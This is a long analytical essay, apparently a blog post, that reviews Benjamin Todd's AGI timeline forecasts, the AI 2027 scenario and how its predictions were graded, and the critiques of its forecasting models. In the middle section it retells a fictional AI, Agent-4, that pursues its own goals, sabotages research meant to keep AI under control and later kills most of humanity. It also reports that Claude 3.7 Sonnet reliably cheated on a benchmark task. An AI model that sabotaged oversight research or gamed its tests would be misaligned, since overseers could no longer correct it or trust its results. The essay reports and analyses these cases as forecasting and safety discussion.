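**Money.** A $10 billion training run was already affordable for the largest technology companies in 2025. Todd estimated that a further tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions, and the one after that trillions. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point,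 they have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors.

Frontier AI revenue has grown fast enough to keep lenders interested. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put its growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. By the end of September, the 2026 rate had fallen to 5.5-fold. Anthropic drove much of the acceleration, because its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Todd had warned that Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. The revenue extrapolation requires revenue to at least triple every year for several more years.

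**Chips.** In 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make many more AI chips by making fewer phone chips. But AI chips already take up about half of its most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. The factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours says that even with ASML at full capacity, chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year, compared with the three- to fivefold annual growth of recent years.

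Growth in the supply of new AI computing power has already slowed. Todd assumed that the world's total computing power for AI was tripling every year, which is close to the 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022 that Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

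The capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents grew faster because newer chips are better at this work than their raw speed suggests. The largest single sites have kept pace with the total. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which helps with the biggest training runs. Even so, chips are scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. The price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the first months of 2026.

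**Power.** Todd expected AI chips to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40%. 80,000 Hours cites a RAND estimate of 8.4% for AI's share that year and others between 3.5% and 5%. The American grid matters most because 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The country could build enough power plants for a further tenfold increase, but that would take time, and regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay it. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so the companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it, but paying more wouldn't get a power plant built by next year.

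If the research workforce has to double every one to three years, companies will eventually run out of talented people to hire. Todd guesses that growth can last until the end of the decade and will slow in the early 2030s. He offers less evidence for this than for the limits on chips and power, and admits that it's hard to distinguish people who are advancing AI from those who are just selling it.

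### Does a missed 2030 mean a long wait?

Todd thinks AGI is most likely to arrive while the inputs are growing fastest. If AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to reach it, then the chance of AGI arriving in any year is proportional to the number of tenfold increases in that year. The table applies this to three possible futures after 2028. The 500-fold gain in the third column is roughly the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took two and a half years.

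| After 2028 | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a 500-fold gain | Chance of AGI per year, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 12-fold | 2.5 years | Same |
| Computing power grows 50% a year, efficiency still triples | 4.5-fold | 4.1 years | 60% |
| Both grow 50% a year | 2.25-fold | 7.7 years | 33% |

Even in the bottom row, the yearly chance falls only to a third of today's. If AI is one GPT-sized step short of AGI at the end of 2028, AGI arrives in 2031, 2033 or 2036. The wait becomes very long only if AI is still several steps short when growth slows, or if it lacks something that more computation cannot provide.

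The 2025 article overstated the drop. Todd wrote that if computing power and efficiency each grew by 50% a year, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years. At those rates it would take under eight. Fourteen years is about right only if their combined growth is about 50% a year. The update gives more sensible numbers, with two years' worth of progress taking five to seven years.

Todd also no longer treats the choice as either-or. The update gives three scenarios: 40% for transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including decades of fairly normal life with better tools. If the fast scenario ends with 2029, these figures imply a yearly chance of about 15% until then and about 11% from 2030 to 2035. The decline is gentle, and Todd says the percentages can easily move by 25 points from one day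 to the next. 2030 is therefore less a deadline than roughly the point when the yearly chance starts to fall.

The other possibility is that AI replaces the scarce researchers. AI agents would be plentiful. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on the number that could soon exist at nearly 2 billion, if they all ran on cheap models. But replacing researchers does not produce more chips. If AI only keeps efficiency tripling every year, the result is the middle row of the table. Efficiency would have to improve eightfold a year to restore twelvefold growth, which is nearly twice today's pace on a logarithmic scale.

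AI would have to make researchers something like four times as productive, or more, just to make up for the slowdown in chips, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Todd cites an estimate by Anthropic that making its researchers four times as productive would less than double the overall pace of progress. AI systems doing research would also use chips that experiments need. If AI raised productivity further, progress could speed up, and the updated article describes a feedback loop that fits three to five years of progress into less than one. Which of Todd's scenarios comes true depends on whether AI becomes that helpful before chips run short.

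### How Todd's own numbers turned out

In October 2026, Todd reviewed his forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The first row of the table below comes from his March 2025 article, where he meant the numbers as rough extensions of trends. He made the other forecasts from August 2025 onwards, as a member of the LEAP forecasting panel.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | What happened |
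|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, 50% success | 6 hours at the end of 2026 | About a working week in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, 80% success | 6 hours at the end of 2026 | About 3 hours in September 2026 |
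| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of frontier AI companies | $225 billion at the end of 2026 | About $100 billion in July 2026 |

Three of the five panel forecasts are within the ranges he gave, and the other two, on maths and programming, were much too slow. He counts about three of the informal March numbers as on track and three or four as too slow. He may have been too optimistic only about revenue. He also counts the six-hour forecast at 80% success as on track, which is generous, because AI had reached three hours by April and the updated 80,000 Hours article still gives three hours for September. Doubling every four months from September would reach six hours in January 2027.

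Todd's main claim in 2025, that all four drivers would keep working, has held so far. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a record that Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Todd was also right that most of the economy would carry on much as normal.

He names two errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it like going from 10% to 12%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

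These errors explain only part of the miss on FrontierMath. The best score was 24% at the end of 2024, after o3, and 40.7% a year later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* That slightly more than doubled the odds, from about 1:3 to about 2:3, and another year at that pace would have given about 60% at the end of 2026. AI reached 94% three months before then, so progress in maths must have sped up considerably in 2026, and Todd admits that he gave too little weight to further acceleration. The March article had done better, with a range for the end of 2026 from 50% to a nearly perfect score, but by August he had lowered his forecast to 32%.

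He had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and discovering something new. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, by the end of 2027, and it did so fifteen months before that date. This counts against part of the strongest objection he raised to his own argument in 2025, that AI would master well-defined tasks while original insight remained a human job. The objection also covers long, messy work with no clear right answer. We can learn little about that kind of work from his two big misses, which were in maths and programming, where a computer can check the result.

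## The AI 2027 scenario and how it has compared with events

Todd's argument ends where AI either starts to speed up its own development or runs short of chips. On 3 April 2025, a few weeks after he published it, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, which describes how the first possibility could play out to its end, with dates and numbers. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

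### How the authors wrote it

The overall idea for AI 2027 came from Daniel Kokotajlo. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and before he worked at OpenAI, he published a shorter scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He predicted in it that models would reason in written steps, that the United States would restrict chip exports and that training runs would cost $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander also lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected never happened. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

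Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, wrote the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety and policy, joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The authors wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and when they reached an ending they scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments, and received comments from more than 100 people.

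Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed to predict accurately and hoped the events they described would not happen. Lifland told AXRP that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. A detailed story gives critics something specific to dispute, and the group planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

A story made only of the most likely events would have too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. AI 2027 therefore includes some unlikely events, and Lifland thinks it should have included more. The authors also had to commit to details they doubted, and Lifland recalls giving only a 10% or 20% chance to the particular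 goals that the AI develops in the story.

### The story

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that represents whichever real one is ahead. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. Coding agents do better. OpenBrain then builds the largest data centres in the world and trains Agent-1, a model designed to help with AI research, with 200 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

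By early 2026, OpenBrain is making progress on AI software 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. China's government responds in mid-2026 by merging the country's AI projects and concentrating its chips. In early 2027, with coding almost fully automated, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. The theft brings China within a few months of OpenBrain.

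The intelligence explosion takes up the rest of 2027. AI does most of OpenBrain's research, which now runs ten times as fast as before and produces Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Agent-4 has its own goals, and staff find signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep AI under control. An employee leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down, and the scenario describes both outcomes.

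- **Race.** OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 builds a successor that shares its goals, and companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to it. In 2028 robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to merge their AI systems into one that serves both countries, unaware that neither system is loyal to its makers. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills almost all of them with a biological weapon.
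- **Slowdown.** OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and switches to a safer design. The new AI turns out to be trustworthy, although the company's lead over China is too short for anyone to be sure of that in advance. Power ends up with fewer than a hundred technology magnates and American officials.

The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They wrote the slowdown ending partly to show that they were not certain of disaster, and found it harder to write. According to Lifland, they also tried a version in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months, but could not find a realistic way for the United States and China to wait that long.

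### The year in the title

By publication, 2027 was still the authors' most likely year for this explosion, but it was no longer any author's median estimate. Alexander announced the scenario under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He described it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a 20% chance of things going at least that fast. A co-author gave the same figure in a comment on the essay *My AI Predictions for 2027*.

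One early critic found it odd to publish a warning that, by the AI 2027 team's own median forecasts, would probably be discredited just before anyone needed it. The team replied that every author gave superhuman coders at least a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. A 20% chance of something this serious justifies a detailed scenario. But the team also conceded that it could lose a lot of credibility if 2027 passed uneventfully, and that perhaps it should have set the scenario later.

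The authors disclosed their medians in a footnote on the front page and in interviews. They did not add a note to the main text until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. It explained that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". By then many readers had taken the title as the prediction.

### Grading the predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. They scored each numerical prediction with a pace multiplier. A score of 1 means events moved at the scenario's pace, 0.5 means half as fast, and 2 means twice as fast.

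The prediction about company value shows how the multiplier works. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives a pace of roughly 0.42, close to the authors' figure of 0.44.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
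|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5%, then 81% by the end of the year | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | A central path from the authors' model | Slightly ahead of that path | 1.04 |
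| AI's speed-up of AI research | 1.5 times by early 2026 | About where the authors had thought it was in early 2025 | 0.17 |

Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although the authors' best guess was that no company had yet trained a model with more computation than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The time-horizon score depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Measured against the graph the authors first shared, which contained an error, progress was only 0.66 times the predicted pace.

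Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. In a survey for 2025, the forecast for the end of the year was 88%, seven points too high. The score for company value is noisy because a private company's valuation changes mostly when it raises money. By spring 2026, private trades valued the leading companies at near $1 trillion, about the scenario's figure for April, so the score had risen from 0.44 to roughly 1 within months.

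The authors put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their reason for preferring the lower figure is sensible, because they are most unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power.

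In the scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would instead run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### From 65% to between 70% and 90%

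In July 2026 the authors added a note to the grading that put the pace of progress at about 75% of the scenario's. The following month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them. With that range, the same arithmetic puts the start of the intelligence explosion between March and October 2027. Lifland's own median for the automated coder was still January 2030, so he gave the dates calculated this way only limited weight.

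The February and August figures are not strictly comparable. In August the authors dropped their predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 and for computing power in late 2025 because those predictions were old. Removing the poor SWE-bench result probably raised the average, while removing the computing predictions, which had mostly come true, may have lowered it. They also began to score AI's speed-up of research separately for public models and those that companies use internally.

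By then their largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, but they believe the survey was a poor measure and that people were paying much more attention than a year before.

The descriptions of AI products in *AI 2027* have held up well. OpenAI launched an agent in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip, but it struggled to attract users. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that annualised revenue from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose from $500 million in September 2025 to more than $2.5 billion by the following spring. The authors called their scenario's section on early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", very accurate.

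They also marked as on track a prediction that AI could give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels for biology. That grade is generous, since Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the stricter level. This is a reason for caution, but it does not establish that the help is substantial.

The scenario has done worse on politics and competition. No company has had a lead as large as OpenBrain's. At the start of 2026, the gap between the top American companies was two months at most. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, retells the story with two rivals only a month behind. A close race makes the slowdown ending harder to reach, because a company that paused for a few months would lose its lead to an American rival,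 even without competition from China.

The scenario's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", mostly did not match events. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged its AI companies or made acquiring chips an overriding priority. However, the best Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the six months in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues also judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were less secure than OpenBrain is at that point in the scenario.

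### The dispute over research speed-up

A few months after the February grading, a critic objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The most important part of the forecast is how much AI speeds up AI research, since everything that happens in the scenario's 2027 depends on it, and the pace on that measure was only 17%.

Kokotajlo replied that the score was so low because the authors' starting estimate was too high. Invented numbers that produce the same score illustrate his point. Suppose the authors believed in April 2025 that AI was making research 20% faster and expected 50% by December, but the true figures were 5% in April and 25% in December. The speed-up then grew by 5 of the expected 30 points when measured from the authors' estimate, or 17% of the predicted pace, but by 20 points when measured from the true starting figure,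 or 67% of that pace.

Lifland and colleagues had reason to revise their starting figure. A randomised trial by METR, published after the scenario, found that experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. So the 17% does not mean that AI's contribution to research grew at a sixth of the expected rate. But even if the speed-up grows at the expected rate, it reaches each level late when it starts lower, and they accept that the low score reflects a real delay.

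This quantity is also the hardest to measure. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo infer that research as a whole sped up by much less, because experiments have to wait for computing power however fast people write the code. The score of 0.17 is therefore based on two educated guesses.

Others object that the grading covers the wrong years. Until early 2027, the scenario describes AI getting steadily better and more useful, which people who reject the idea of an intelligence explosion could also have predicted. The later part depends on automated AI research speeding up further AI research within months, which nothing that happened in 2025 could test.

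Even so, the first part was a harder test than this suggests. When Todd compared forecasts made over the previous 18 months, he found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, and that company leaders were almost the only group that had been too optimistic. *AI 2027* also overestimated the pace, but its error was smaller than the one most forecasters made in the other direction. At 75% of the predicted pace, 12 months of predicted progress takes 16 months.

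### Where the scenario should be by the end of 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what they would watch for by the end of the year. In the scenario, the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by then, and AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast. They doubted that even these figures would be enough to tell whether the intelligence explosion would begin in 2027.

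AI 2027 also predicted a coding time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% success. Todd put the actual figure at about three hours in September. METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well, but even a true figure of six hours would be more than four doublings short. At one doubling every four months, that is a delay of about a year and a half. The shortfall is so large because the scenario's forecast steepens sharply in 2026, rising from roughly one hour to 120 in a single year.

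In February, the time horizon was on pace with the scenario, and research speed-up was the scenario's worst-scoring prediction. By late 2026, the time horizon was far behind the scenario, while a November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was ahead of it.

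## The forecasting models behind AI 2027 and their critics

The dates in *AI 2027* rest partly on two models that its authors published alongside the story. The timelines forecast estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, and the takeoff forecast estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the timelines forecast's code and called the model bad. The authors disputed most of the criticism, but corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved one of the model's medians by more than two years.

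### How much coding a superhuman coder does

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI system that a company could run as 30 agents for every research engineer it employs, each coding 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers could then run 15,000 agents, which would do as much coding as 450,000 copies of its best engineer. The agents have to handle tasks from any researcher's specialism, but people may still decide which experiments to run.

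### Method one: extend the time-horizon trend

The simpler method extends METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. It starts in spring 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If the superhuman coder needs a horizon of H, the number of doublings still to come is

n = log₂(H / 15 minutes)

Lifland and Jurkovic took 4.5 months as their central estimate of the doubling time, a compromise between METR's seven months for the whole trend and about three and a half for 2024 onwards. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the wait is 4.5 × n months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is

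4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Lifland gave each of these two paths a 45% chance, while Jurkovic gave the first 50% and the second 40%. Both gave a 10% chance that doublings would get slower.

| Forecaster | Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait, steady doubling | Wait, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months of work (about 250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland | 10 years of work (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

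Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could take over the coding. He set the threshold at ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were slower than a company's best staff. He was very unsure of this number, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years. On the accelerating path, going from one end of that range to the other moves the date by only 13 months.

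The method then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have their models before the public does.

These waits are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the model shortens them to allow for AI's help with research. It treats better algorithms as half of AI progress and more computing power as the other half. In Lifland's version, AI makes work on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. AI does not speed up the growth of computing power, so overall progress reaches a little under five times the 2024 pace. With Lifland's central numbers and steady doubling, 77 months of progress take about 40 calendar months in the published code.

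The first year and a half of data fits either path. With an April 2025 start and without AI's help, steady doubling gives an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours in September 2026, and the accelerating path gives 5.7 hours. Todd's figure for that month was about three hours. But if the reported 50% horizon of a working week is right, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the actual 80% horizon would be between seven and ten hours.

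### Method two: a benchmark, then the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI-research engineering tasks from METR. Examples include making low-level code run faster and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. Each task is scored on a continuous scale rather than pass or fail. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, while the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6 by making many attempts and keeping the highest score.

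Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

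An AI with that score still couldn't do an engineer's job. The forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each gap. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the total time is the sum of these estimates.

| Gap to close after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
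| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The particular work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums of the medians are somewhat low because each estimate has a long tail of much higher values, which makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians. The simulation again reduces the number of months to account for AI's help, which has the opposite effect. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, when companies may struggle to keep raising their spending.

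FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed the third column. The forecasters then adjusted the models' dates for whatever they thought the models left out:

| Forecaster | Method one, median | Method two, median | Final judgment, median and 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

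### Why FutureSearch said 2033

FutureSearch had the shortest estimate of the three for month-long projects, so its later date does not come from doubting METR's trend. Nearly all the difference comes from the other gaps, as Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explains in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*.

The biggest disagreement was over work without feedback. Companies train models on tasks where a person or a test can score the answer. If a software project takes people six months, Schwarz finds it hard to see how developing an AI that can do it could take much less than six months, because people would have to produce the training examples or check the results. RE-Bench provided some evidence for this worry. AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, which suggests that the agents relied on trial and error.

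Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that AI's ability to handle large codebases would grow as steadily as its ability to handle long tasks. FutureSearch thought a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line program was a different kind of job and might need new training methods. It also expected the price of AI output to fall tenfold a year instead of fiftyfold. It thought the most likely unforeseen problem was teamwork between agents, since even a narrow project requires someone to divide the work and combine the results.

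Outside the model, FutureSearch added about a year for events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, government intervention, or companies putting other products first. Schwarz nonetheless liked the method and called the other forecasters' work excellent. The forecasters all filled in the same table. Lifland and Jurkovic said they had better data on long projects and on cost and speed than on the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously.

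### Titotal's critique

Titotal mainly criticised the accelerating path in method one. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the second formula can never give more than 45 months. The curve therefore reaches any horizon the superhuman coder might need by about the start of 2029, and is infinite from then on.

The starting horizon hardly matters either. If AI in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times shorter than 15 minutes, it would need 36 more doublings. Those would take over 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each, but they add only eight months on the accelerating path.

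*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a long reply published in December 2025, says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because on an accelerating curve a weaker AI is further back, where doublings are slower. This is a sensible rule for using the curve, but a related problem remains. The date at which the curve becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling, 4.5 months, and the 10% by which each later doubling shortens. At 8%, the curve becomes infinite after 56 months, and at 15%, after 30. The April model allowed no uncertainty in the 10%, though Lifland added a range for it in a revision the following month.

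AI 2027 argued that doublings of the time horizon should get easier, partly because an AI better than people at everything would have an infinite horizon. It also argued that long tasks share skills. Any project lasting months requires planning, splitting the work into parts and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these improves at all long tasks together, whereas short tasks each depend on particular knowledge. Titotal doubted this second argument, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

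Lifland also compared the curve with his own sense of how hard the steps are, making his estimates before he worked out what they implied. They implied that each doubling should be about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. By these estimates, the curve bends too much at first and too little later. He kept it because he found nothing equally simple that fitted better. The authors now think they should have given acceleration more than a 45% chance, but this particular curve is still a convenient choice with little evidence for it.

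### A bug, a wrong graph and an unused calculation

Titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it gave sensible values for the past. It implied that AI had made AI research 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain was 3% to 30%. For some earlier dates, it implied that AI had been slowing research down.

The cause turned out to be a bug. The model has to raise the research multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 along the way. Lifland had meant the part above 1, the actual gain from AI, to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway along, the multiplier would then be

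1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code applied the constant percentage to the whole multiplier instead, giving

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Halfway to the superhuman coder, the published model assumed that AI tripled the speed of work on algorithms, but its author had intended not quite a doubling. In the example above, where 77 months of progress took 40 months, the intended formula gives 50 months. The authors found that fixing the bug in the full simulation delayed the median by nine months.

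With the bug fixed, the accelerating path fits METR's past data much better, though the authors attribute this largely to luck. The steady path fits the earliest models worse.

Titotal also objected to a graph that the *AI 2027* team had put on its website and shared online. No run of the model had produced the curve it showed, and each doubling on the curve was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. When new METR results came out, Alexander and Kokotajlo compared them with this curve and said the results seemed to support the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was too early to tell.

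The authors apologised. They later found that a separate bug had also kept the curve from matching its caption. They maintain that the graph understated their case, since it showed higher horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results would have looked better against a real run. That is true, but readers had no way of knowing it, because the graph showed only a curve drawn to look roughly like the model's output.

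titotal found that the simulation in method two did not use the S-curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. It used dates that the forecasters had typed in, which differed from the fitted curve and from each other. The write-up listed these dates, but a reader could easily have thought that they came from the fit. The authors clarified the text and more or less agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose, blaming a shortage of time. They dropped the step from their next model. They defended assuming a ceiling for the scores, arguing that METR's estimates of what was achievable and the best human results both showed room to improve.

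One of AI 2027's original arguments for acceleration also had to be dropped. AI 2027 had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that correcting for this would make the trend curve upwards more. Titotal showed that the correction would more likely make recent progress look slower, since part of the apparent speed-up came from earlier release dates.

### How far the dates moved

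Lifland's median for method one was originally August 2027. In May 2025 he revised the model, mostly at the suggestion of another critic, Peter Johnson, and the median moved to February 2029. Thirteen of those 18 months came from a better treatment of diminishing returns, the tendency of each advance to take more research than the last. Fixing the bug that titotal exposed added another nine months, moving the median to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

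The authors call such changes normal for a young field, and they paid each critic $500. They also argue that a 30% chance still makes superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, which was their main point. But the model's median moved by 27 months within its first year without any new data about AI, so its forecasts were less certain than its graphs suggested.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended the forecast in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, but he agreed that the model breaks when its starting horizon changes a lot, that it needed more uncertainty throughout, and that the list of gaps was mostly guesswork. He would have kept something like method one, with both the amount of acceleration and its start time uncertain.

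He countered that titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, with or without a good model, and that nobody had offered a better one. The authors make the same argument using the decision whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Ignoring AGI in that decision amounts to assuming that it is far away. Titotal advised choosing plans that work under extreme uncertainty and avoiding ones that would backfire if the forecast is wrong. The authors agree, but think people still need rough probabilities to identify those plans.

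Mowshowitz was less convincing about the past data. He saw little point in making the accelerating curve fit earlier years, because he thought it described something that hadn't happened yet. But titotal found signs of the model's most serious bug by running the model backwards.

Titotal's most general point was that many different curves fit METR's data. Some of titotal's examples reached a superhuman coder within a year, others took about ten years, and one never got there. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it could have appeared on their own blog. Choosing between the curves takes judgment, but they did not add a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" until December 2025, eight months after publishing it.

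### From years to months: the takeoff forecast

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario, and ask how long the company would then take to reach superintelligence if it never increased the computing power it uses for training. They add a milestone between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, called the superintelligent AI researcher. The gap between this AI and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best human researcher and the company's median researcher, measured in doublings of the value of their work.

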